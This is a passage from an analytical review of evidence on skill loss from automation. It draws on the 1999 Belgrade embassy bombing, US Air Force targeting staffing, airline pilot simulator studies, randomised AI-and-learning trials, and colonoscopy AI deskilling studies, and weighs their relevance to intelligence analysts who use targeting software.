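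Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, told Congress as deputy defence secretary that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had included the method used to find it, but that they did not normally ask how an analyst had located a target. If he is right, some reviewers had enough skill to refute the nomination but lacked one line of information and a reason to ask for it. This doesn't excuse the people at the three CIA meetings, who could have asked about the method.

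The CIA as an organisation probably lacked some of the necessary skill, apparently because it had never acquired it. The agency normally advised on which kinds of target mattered most. Tenet said this was the first time it had proposed and assembled a whole nomination by itself, and that it had no procedural guidelines for the officers involved. It was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999).

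The government as a whole had plenty of area knowledge, but nobody consulted the people who had it. American officials had visited the new embassy, its address was in the phone book, and a 1997 intelligence report gave it correctly. In Salon's *Why the Chinese embassy was bombed* (1999), published within days of the strike, an unnamed senior intelligence official says that no CIA officer on the targeting team had an up-to-date, walking familiarity with Belgrade.

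In an internal memo from the same month, the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), analysts who had been advising on which targets to avoid wrote that they had "no special expertise or knowledge" with which to correct the mistake. They had followed an online discussion of the nomination without taking part. They were defending themselves, but their statement fits the official accounts. A CIA operative with the opposite interest argued in a lawsuit that his boss could have prevented the strike by checking with sources who knew the city at first hand, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. His lawyers said he was one of the employees whom the agency had falsely blamed.

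### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer nearly refuted the target. He heard about the nomination by chance, outside his usual work, but he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away from the nominated building. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and told him so. That evening he found further information that tended to confirm his belief, but he didn't manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He didn't yet know that the target was on the strike list.

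He returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the bombing was due that night. He couldn't reach the man he had spoken to, so he told another officer in Naples, and found out that the aircraft was already on its way. Staff in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. No senior manager heard about the problem in time.

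He had evidence about the directorate that did not come from the three maps, and it was enough to show that the nomination was probably wrong. He never suspected that the building was an embassy, and he had not built a rival target folder. His case supports the idea that one well-placed person can refute a target with much less work than it takes to build one, and that an organisation can waste the refutation if it has no quick way to act on it.

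Swan (2000) reported for Voice of America that the following April the CIA fired one employee and punished six others. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), Tenet praised the officer who had raised the doubts for going "well beyond the call of duty". The praise was probably fair, but it suggests that checking the location was not part of the officer's job, and it is hard to say whose job it was.

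### How the Air Force lost its targeting specialists

The decline of targeting in the US Air Force affected a whole profession and took much longer than the embassy bombing, which involved a handful of people over two months.

*The Evolution of Air Force Targeting* (Glock, 1994) describes how the Air Force repeatedly built up targeting expertise during wars and neglected it afterwards. The Air Force created a career field for targeting officers in 1954, after the Korean War had exposed a shortage of trained people. By 1969, during the Vietnam War, it had nearly run out of experienced targeting staff and was filling their posts with people who had little or no experience. It set up a formal targeting course in 1974.

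After the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force abolished the targeting career field and closed the course. Glock, then an Air Force captain, says the reasons were money and manpower, as keeping generalists seemed cheaper than keeping trained specialists. He was arguing for the specialty, but he acknowledges that the specialists had worked with poor materials. In July 1990, the main database of installations lacked 40 per cent of the targets that American forces would later strike in the war.

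*Air Force Intelligence Officer Targeteers* (Rozumski, 2011), a master's thesis by an Air Force major, reports that the Air Force merged its targeting officers into a broader intelligence category in 1992. By 1993 that category was short of people, partly because targeting officers had left during the cuts. The service filled the gaps by moving in officers from other jobs and training more new ones. In 1998 it combined all its intelligence officers into a single specialty. It had opened a new targeting course in 1994, but its basic intelligence schools cut their teaching of traditional targeting subjects from weeks to days.

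Rozumski takes his staffing figures from the Greybeard study, a 2008 review of Air Force targeting. Target intelligence posts across the commands fell from 950 in 1991 to 250 in 2008, a drop of 74 per cent. At Air Force headquarters, the number of people managing targeting fell from 15 to two between 2002 and 2008. He adds that demand meanwhile rose a hundredfold, but this figure compares two different measures, about 300 precision-guided weapons delivered in 1991 and 30,000 target nominations in 2003.

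Promotion rules made the problem worse. Rozumski cites a 2005 RAND study that found the Air Force discouraged intelligence officers from taking several postings in one area, because this hurt their chances of promotion. Officers who wanted promotion therefore had good reason to leave targeting just as they were becoming competent at it.

Posts are a poor measure of skill, however, and the Air Force's record in these years was uneven. Smith compares six air campaigns in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, a 2025 article in a US Air Force journal. He finds that a shortage of trained targeting analysts hampered imagery work and target development in the 1999 war against Yugoslavia. But he considers the 2003 invasion of Iraq the best-prepared campaign in the service's history, although it took place in the middle of the decline. By 2002 the planners had 4,000 potential targets,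 and they later compiled a no-strike list of more than 1,000 facilities.

In Iraq, area knowledge and time probably made up for a lack of specialists, since American forces had watched the country for a decade and planners had more than a year to prepare. In Libya in 2011, planners had only 21 days before the first strikes, and a senior targeting officer recalled that many of the records on Libyan military sites were two decades old. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Targeting Atrophy*, the general in charge of Air Force intelligence says that the service had lost some of its targeting capability over the previous ten years and was "pretty much running out of targeting capacity" over Libya.

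### How long the rebuilding took

The Greybeard study prompted the Air Force to restore a separate targeting specialty for enlisted staff in 2009, and its first students graduated in 2010. The Air Force also gave officers going into targeting jobs a seven-week course instead of a few days' teaching. Three years after the study, a new Air Force Targeting Center produced 78 per cent of the coalition's targeting materials for Libya. So the service could restore some of its output fairly quickly once it decided to.

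Experience took longer to rebuild. In early 2011, 76 per cent of intelligence staff in the combat wings were in their first such posting, and nearly 20 per cent had retrained from other jobs with no targeting experience. In 2025, 33 years after the Air Force abolished the targeting officer specialty, Smith was still calling for a proper career path to rebuild officers' expertise.

Rebuilding took less time than these dates can suggest, because most of the delay was in noticing the problem and deciding to fix it. Eighteen years passed between the end of the officer specialty and the first new enlisted graduates, but the Air Force did not receive the study that alarmed it until 16 years into that period. Rozumski suggests that the long low-intensity conflicts after the Gulf War gave the service little opportunity to assess itself. A unit that relies on software might also go for years without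 an event that exposes a lack of skill.

In the war against the Islamic State, some of what looked like lost targeting skill was apparently a lack of demand for it. For more than a year after the bombing began in 2014, the American-led coalition had no planned campaign and mostly struck targets as they appeared. General Mark Welsh, a former head of the Air Force, blamed staffing cuts between 1992 and 2013, which had drained expertise. But a new air commander took over in June 2015 and made planned targeting a priority, and within months the coalition was bombing many oil infrastructure targets. Smith concludes that the targeting process may have been underused rather than broken.

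Targeting skill declined mostly because specialists left, the Air Force cut their posts, and officers who got days of training instead of weeks did not learn it. Nobody seems to have tested whether individual targeting officers became worse at the job.

### Using these failures as a baseline

Neither the embassy bombing nor the Air Force's decline shows any effect of machine nomination. The bombing does show that a review can fail when the reviewers use the same data as the person who nominated the target. If a program takes a building's coordinates from a database and a checker confirms them against the same database, the review can fail as European Command's did. The problem predates AI, and whether checkers do this today is an empirical question.

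Claims about error rates also need a baseline. Hamre said that, among about 900 targets struck in 1999, the embassy strike was the only case of staff misidentifying a target during its development. That would be an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, but the true figure may well have been higher, because the cause of 14 incidents of unintended damage was still unknown when he spoke. The military also heard about the embassy mistake within hours because the building belonged to a foreign government. If another strike had destroyed the wrong empty office, the damage report might have listed it as a success.

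At the other extreme, Glock reports that a headquarters group nominated 220 targets during the Korean War, and that 20 per cent did not exist. Error rates for human targeting staff have therefore ranged from one target in 900 to one in five, depending on their training, the time they had and how strictly someone counted. Critics and suppliers can make almost any software look dangerous or safe by choosing which of these rates to compare it with.

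The choice of starting date matters just as much. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the average American targeting analyst would have scored 80 out of 100 on a test of building targets in 1991, 50 in 2008 and 65 in 2017, and would score 60 today. That is a loss of 20 points since 1991, most of it before Maven existed, but a gain of 10 since 2008. Even the five-point fall since 2017 could understate the software's effect, because skills were recovering at the time. If the average would have reached 75 by now without the software, the software lowered it by 15 points.

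## Experiments that take the aid away

Blaming software for a loss of skill requires an estimate of how people would have performed without it. Experimenters can get that estimate by giving an aid to some people but not others, then testing everyone without it. They have done this with students, programmers and paid online volunteers, mostly over an hour or two. Other researchers have switched off automation that airline pilots had used for years. Nobody appears to have done either with targeting analysts, so the value of the results depends on how closely each task resembles the analysts' work.

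### Airline pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator over about five hours. The pilots, all volunteers from US airlines, had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. They had spent about 73 per cent of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next.

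The first tests covered hand-eye control (reading the instruments and moving the controls). The pilots flew on autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed where to steer, then by hand with only the basic instruments. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot, 11 of 48 with the steering display and 7 of 48 with basic instruments. These differences were not statistically significant. Oddly, when the pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, they made more speed errors with the steering display (12 in 32) than without it (2 in 32).

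Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots' hand-eye skills were a little rusty but mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering display off.

The pilots did much worse at the mental work. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and its map and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a method all of them had learned thoroughly but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged by two nautical miles or more where to break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. The others' errors came mostly from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide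 what came next.

In the last tests, Casner and colleagues made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that normally warns pilots of such failures.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
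| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but about a third did not check a second altimeter or heading indicator, though the cockpit had working ones. All five who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. The missing warnings resemble the Minab case, where some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and it did not.

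The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. We don't know how many of these pilots would have made the same errors early in their careers, or how equally experienced pilots from unautomated aircraft would have done. Navigating by beacon is also harder than letting a computer do it, and most of the pilots had never flown to the airport in the simulation. With only 16 pilots, the percentages are uncertain too. If nine diagnose a fault, the true rate among similar pilots could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

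Casner and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the pilots had forgotten things. They cite a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying and tested them again after four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their mental skills deteriorated significantly. Mengelkoch and colleagues measured skills before the break, but their pilots stopped flying altogether, whereas the 747 pilots flew about 620 hours a year.

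Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who watch a computer navigate for 620 hours a year may get worse at navigating because some of them stop following what it does. They asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, 20 per cent of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5 per cent when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, but the sample was so small that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The finding also doesn't show that mind-wandering had eroded anyone's skill over the years, because a pilot who finds it hard to concentrate might daydream and make errors on the same afternoon.

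### Recent practice or long experience

Haslbeck and Hoermann tested many more pilots in *Flying the Needles* (2016), though only on hand-eye skill. They randomly selected 126 airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul routes, had them fly an approach by hand without the steering display, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, did worse, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

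In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 hours of experience but averaged 3.4 landings in the past month, while the first officers had about 3,400 hours and averaged 16.6 landings. After a scripted fault disabled the autopilot during an approach to Munich, seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits for keeping a licence. Nine failures are too few to estimate the difference in failure rates precisely, but on a finer measure the captains' average error was more than twice the first officers'.

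The captains were also 20 years older, flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, and had spent their latest simulator sessions on decision-making, while the first officers had practised manual flying. *Flying the Needles* partly solves this problem because it includes long-haul first officers and short-haul captains, so differences in rank cannot fully explain the effect of the route. It cannot rule out explanations based on differences between the aircraft, or between the pilots who end up flying each kind of route. Random selection does avoid a sample of volunteers who are proud of their flying. *Stirring the Pot*, a later paper by Haslbeck and Hörmann, again reports a relationship between recent practice and manual skill, especially in long-haul fleets.

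These results seem to conflict with Casner's finding that hand-eye skills were mostly intact. I suspect scoring explains most of the difference. Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, while the German simulators continuously recorded small ones. Pilots could fly noticeably less precisely and still make few deviations large enough for Casner to count.

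Both groups in the 57-pilot study flew highly automated Airbuses, so the study compares pilots with more and less practice, not pilots who had flown with and without automation. For a targeting unit, the equivalent question is how often an analyst builds a target herself, not whether she also has software. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 1995 simulator experiment by Veillette that did compare pilots used to automation with pilots who were not. The pilots used to automation strayed further from the ideal flight path, but this experiment also tested flying by hand.

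Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate but rated their own skill highly. Sutton and colleagues expected novices to overrate themselves after working with an aid, but Gillen's pilots were working professionals. If analysts are similar, asking them in a survey whether they could still build a target would be a poor way to find out.

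### Which flying skills resemble targeting

Pilots' mental skills are a closer match to targeting than their manual ones, because building a target involves very little that resembles holding an aircraft on a beam. Analysts may use some manual and visual skills, such as recognising a lorry from above, but they mostly keep a picture of a place in their heads and revise it as reports come in. Pilots flying without automation have to do the same with their position. Casner told Inside Science that they had to build the picture, rely on it and update it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

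Refuting a target is particularly similar to diagnosing a faulty instrument. A pilot whose heading indicator is off has to work out which of the conflicting readings to believe. An analyst who sees lorries arriving at night has to decide whether they are carrying rockets or irrigation pipes. Both need to investigate after noticing something odd. Six of the 16 pilots did not check their heading against another instrument. Similarly, an analyst might feel uneasy about a yard but approve it as a target without requesting morning imagery.

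The simulator results could overstate or understate how badly analysts would do. Pilots have only seconds or minutes to respond while flying the aircraft, whereas an analyst with an afternoon might recover a half-forgotten method by thinking about it. But the pilots had a chart with the right answer on it and, in two of the three failures, a working instrument a few feet away. The analyst has no instrument to identify a merchant and has to think of that possibility herself, which may make her task harder than the pilots' to do with a rusty skill.

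### Students who lost their tutor

Pilots can only show what happens to people who already had the skill. Evidence about recruits comes from experiments on learning, and the best known is a trial at a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned nearly a thousand mathematics students to different kinds of help. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the results in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023, in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions.

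*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes each session. Students first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group had only these, a second could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third could also use GPT Tutor, which the researchers designed with teachers' help to protect learning. All the students then sat an exam without notes, textbook or AI.

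During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those with no AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor, which offered hints instead of answers, largely removed this harm.

GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice marks while they had it, but Knowledge at Wharton reports that they then did about as well in the exam as students without AI. Students who used AI were also overoptimistic about how much they had learned. An officer who judged recruits by the target folders they produced with software could likewise overestimate how much the recruits had learned.

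Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that GPT Base caused the lower exam scores, though the thousand students are not fully independent cases because classmates share teachers. The trial's main weakness here is that it measured what students learned in one session, not what happened to a skill they already had. The students were also teenagers practising well-defined problems with known answers. Many warnings about AI and learning cite this trial, including the OECD's 2026 education report (described in Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*), so repeated citations shouldn't count as separate evidence.

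### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a smaller trial with people closer to intelligence analysts in age and background. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

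The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 0.74 standard deviations. With 52 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3, so we can be fairly confident of some harm but not of its size. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

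The quiz asked participants to explain concepts, read code and find errors in it, but not to write any. The gap between the groups was largest on the questions about finding errors, the closest these trials come to refuting a target. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI encountered more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them on their own. However, a programmer sees an error message within seconds, while an analyst whose mistake leads to a strike on the wrong building may never find out.

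Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how people in the AI group used the assistant, and sorted them into six patterns:

| What participants used the AI for | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| A question or two at first, then writing the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Fixing or checking their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
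| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Writing code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Explaining concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, and the two who asked questions about the finished code scored highest. This seems encouraging for analysts who check a machine's work, because those two started with a machine's answer and then worked to understand it. People who kept asking the AI whether their code was right scored worst, which is a reason to be wary of software that checks an analyst's reasoning for her.

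But two people is a very small sample, and nobody assigned participants to these patterns at random. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Comparing the six patterns therefore only suggests ways of working worth testing, unlike the comparison between the AI and no-AI groups, which establishes cause.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior" in its summary. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This suggests that experienced analysts, as well as recruits, may fail to learn new things when software does the work. If our analyst moves to another valley where software does the reading, she may keep her tradecraft but never learn what residents there call the mill.

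The trial lasted about an hour and tested one library. Participants had little reason to remember the library, since they would not need it at work, and they took the quiz straight away. In the pilot studies, a quarter to a third of people in the no-AI groups used AI despite instructions not to. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. Without such checks, a trial could easily find no difference between the groups because both had used the same aid.

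### Ten minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether even briefer use makes a difference. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In each, some participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve.

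| Experiment | Solved afterwards, AI group | Solved afterwards, no-AI group | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. A person who couldn't do fractions would usually miss that cutoff without AI but could meet it by copying the AI's answers, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before introducing the AI, and the difference between the groups shrank by more than half.

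The AI group also skipped more problems. In the reading experiment, it skipped 8 per cent after the aid was removed, compared with 1 per cent in the other group. In the improved fractions experiment, it skipped 10 per cent compared with 7, a difference that could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it matters for refutation, because an analyst has to keep looking for a second explanation after finding one that fits. However, the participants earned the same pay whatever they answered, and someone deciding whether to bomb a building has far stronger reasons to keep going.

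In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly used the AI to get answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. This difference may not mean that hints protect skill, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who had it available but didn't use it solved 89 per cent, well above the 77 per cent in the group without AI. Having access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their skill. They were probably already good at fractions and saw no need for help, although the three easy problems in the screening test did not reveal a significant difference between the groups. The same self-selection could explain some of the variation among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

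Skill decay probably doesn't explain these results. In the studies that Arthur and colleagues pooled, people lost almost nothing in the first day without practice, so they should not forget fractions in ten minutes. The group without AI had just practised on the same kind of problem and seen its mistakes corrected, while many people in the AI group had asked the AI for answers instead. They may also have found the work more tedious after seeing how quickly the AI could do it. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning.

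### Professionals, longer trials and better results

Few randomised trials come closer to the situation of an experienced analyst. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and others in which AI enabled business consultants without technical training to do data science tasks, but the consultants did them less well once they lost the AI. Wu and others found a similar pattern in writing tasks such as drafting emails. In these studies, people did not gain a lasting skill from the AI's help, which is different from losing a skill they already had. A recruit who can build good targets only with software may likewise be no worse at it than before he joined, but his unit might wrongly count him as a trained analyst.

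Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui as evidence of effects that last beyond the session. In that trial, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse later. This makes it less likely that every loss in these trials is short-lived, but Barcaui also studied students learning new material.

Some experiments find that AI improves unaided performance. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people studied mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Learning gains were 17 per cent with ChatGPT's hints and under 2 per cent with none. Gains were slightly larger with ChatGPT's hints than with the human tutors' hints, though that difference could be due to chance.

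This is consistent with the Turkish trial, because the comparisons differ. The Turkish students without AI still had their notes and textbook, and those with GPT Base could get finished answers. In the hints experiment, the people without AI got no help. So the effect of an aid on learning depends partly on what it replaces. A recruit who would otherwise puzzle over intercepts next to an experienced colleague could learn much less with software that hands him the answer, but one who would otherwise be alone and confused might learn more with an aid that explains its answers.

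*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant relationship between how long students used AI and its effect on them. This is mildly reassuring about long-term use, but studies of different lengths differ in many other ways, and university courses are short compared with a career. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that existing measurements cannot determine whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population. Controlled studies cover narrow groups, and their results vary a lot with how people use the AI.

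Apparently no study has yet randomly assigned experienced professionals to work with or without an AI aid for months and then tested them all without it. Such a trial would be the best evidence on skill decay. Without one, the lack of evidence that AI aids erode experienced professionals' skills does not show that those skills are safe.

### What an hour can show about a career

The randomised trials show that an aid can make people learn less from a task, at least when it gives them answers. They don't measure how the losses combine over many tasks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a recruit takes ten lessons with an aid and learns 83 per cent as much from each as he would have without it. If the lessons are independent, he finishes the course with 83 per cent of what he would have learned unaided, and may pick up the rest on the job. If he can only build on what he kept from the lesson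 before, the losses multiply and he ends up with about 16 per cent. Target development probably falls somewhere in between, because only some of its skills build on others. A recruit can learn to read imagery without knowing Arabic, but he can't notice that two sources are really one man if he never learned to trace where a report came from.

The studies of airline pilots cover real careers, but researchers did not randomly assign how many years each pilot flew with automation. This could bias the results in either direction. Airlines may give long-haul routes to older pilots whose precision would have declined anyway, which would make the loss from lack of practice look too large. Pilots who lost the most skill may have failed a licence check and left before researchers could test them, which would make the loss look too small.

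There is good causal evidence that relying on an aid can keep people from learning a skill, though only from other fields and over short periods. There is weaker causal evidence that people lose skills they already have, from subjects who more closely resemble veteran analysts. Together, these findings do not make a strong case that years of checking machine output make experts worse. The studies all tested individuals, so they cannot show whether an organisation loses the skill.

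Most of these studies also resemble an outage more than a silent failure, because people knew the help was gone. The faulty instruments in the 747 simulator come closest to a silent failure, since the pilots had no warning and the wrong readings looked like any others. Almost all the pilots still noticed something was wrong, because the readings conflicted with another instrument or with the aircraft's behaviour. A false nomination in which every listed fact is true might give the analyst no such clue.

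## Studies of professionals at work with automated aids

Most of the trials that took an aid away lasted an hour or two and tested people on something they were still learning. Studies of professionals who had worked with an aid for months or years can pick up gradual losses of skill and the effects of a whole workplace, but the researchers could rarely control what else changed at the same time.

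### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark a possible growth on the screen as the camera passes it, much as Maven draws yellow boxes on satellite images.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

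In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.89). At their old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

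The study covers 795 examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 after (734 with it and 648 without). Nobody randomised when the software arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the clinics began taking more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been no busier, because they had stopped doing screening examinations, but the extra patients may have been healthier.

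If 795 of the 1,382 were the usual kind of patient and the doctors were as good as ever, the other 587 would have to be healthy enough that their detection rate was about 14 per cent to bring the average down to 22.4. That is half the usual rate, and about the rate for patients under 60. But the later patients were only slightly younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), and more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas. The extra patients would therefore have to differ in something other than age and sex. That is possible, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of all patients.

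The examinations done with AI are another reason to suspect that the patients changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, still below the earlier 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points. With similar patients, doctors using AI should therefore have beaten their old rate, unless they had lost more skill than the aid could make up for. The gap between 25.3 and 28.4 could be due to chance, though. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the trials overstate what AI adds because the doctors in them may also have done worse than usual whenever it was off.

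The fall was also very uneven:

| Clinic | Before AI | After, on days without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues concede that the large falls at clinics 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to drop back towards the average. This could explain why the best clinics fell most, but not why the four together fell by six points, unless all four happened to have unusually high scores in the autumn. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a difference that could be chance. A general tendency to lean on machines would not obviously affect women so much more, so something local to their clinics or patients may have contributed.

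If the effect is real, lack of practice can hardly be the cause, because the doctors still averaged 34 unaided examinations each in the later period, compared with 42 before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off, and cite an experiment by Troya and others in which doctors moved their eyes less while AI was also searching. If so, the doctors still knew how to search but did it less thoroughly. That is not quite skill decay, nor is it automation bias, because the software had offered nothing to accept. An analyst with the same habit might read raw intercepts less closely when the software was down, even if she had read plenty of them that month.

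### The critics and the contrary results

A commentary published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). The study's researchers became more cautious after other doctors wrote to the journal.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their effort elsewhere. With software detecting growths, a doctor might give less attention to each frame and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if institutions let the unaided skills disappear. The hypothesis is reasonable, and the Polish data give it a little support, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. But they had no software during those examinations, so their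 patients still needed them to concentrate on spotting growths.

In the same exchange of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might learn to look for the software's markings instead of for growths. The original researchers agreed in their reply that trainees deserve study. They described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

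The best contrary evidence so far is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), which followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two results do not come from rival groups. The Norwegian study used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

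| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so a lasting loss of that size among these doctors is unlikely.

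Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software has gone. Their design could also hide a short dip. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 examinations each in the last period. If a doctor's rate fell by six points for the first 20 and then recovered, the average over all 174 would fall by only 0.7 points. So brief a dip would be reassuring for a clinic, but a targeting unit that lost its software in the first week of a war would have to work through it during the fighting.

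The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some of them disliked the tool and used it little, and people who ignore an aid are unlikely to lose skill because of it.

The lack of a significant change among the inexperienced doctors isn't clearly good news, because they might have been expected to improve in the 17 months, on average, between the first and last periods. Their overall rate rose, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a growth had barely changed (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). That figure doesn't adjust for the patients, who tended to be older in the last period and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Some of the doctors also did very few examinations in that period. If the doctors really didn't improve, either the software kept them from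 learning or they had already levelled off, as trainees apparently do after their first few hundred examinations.

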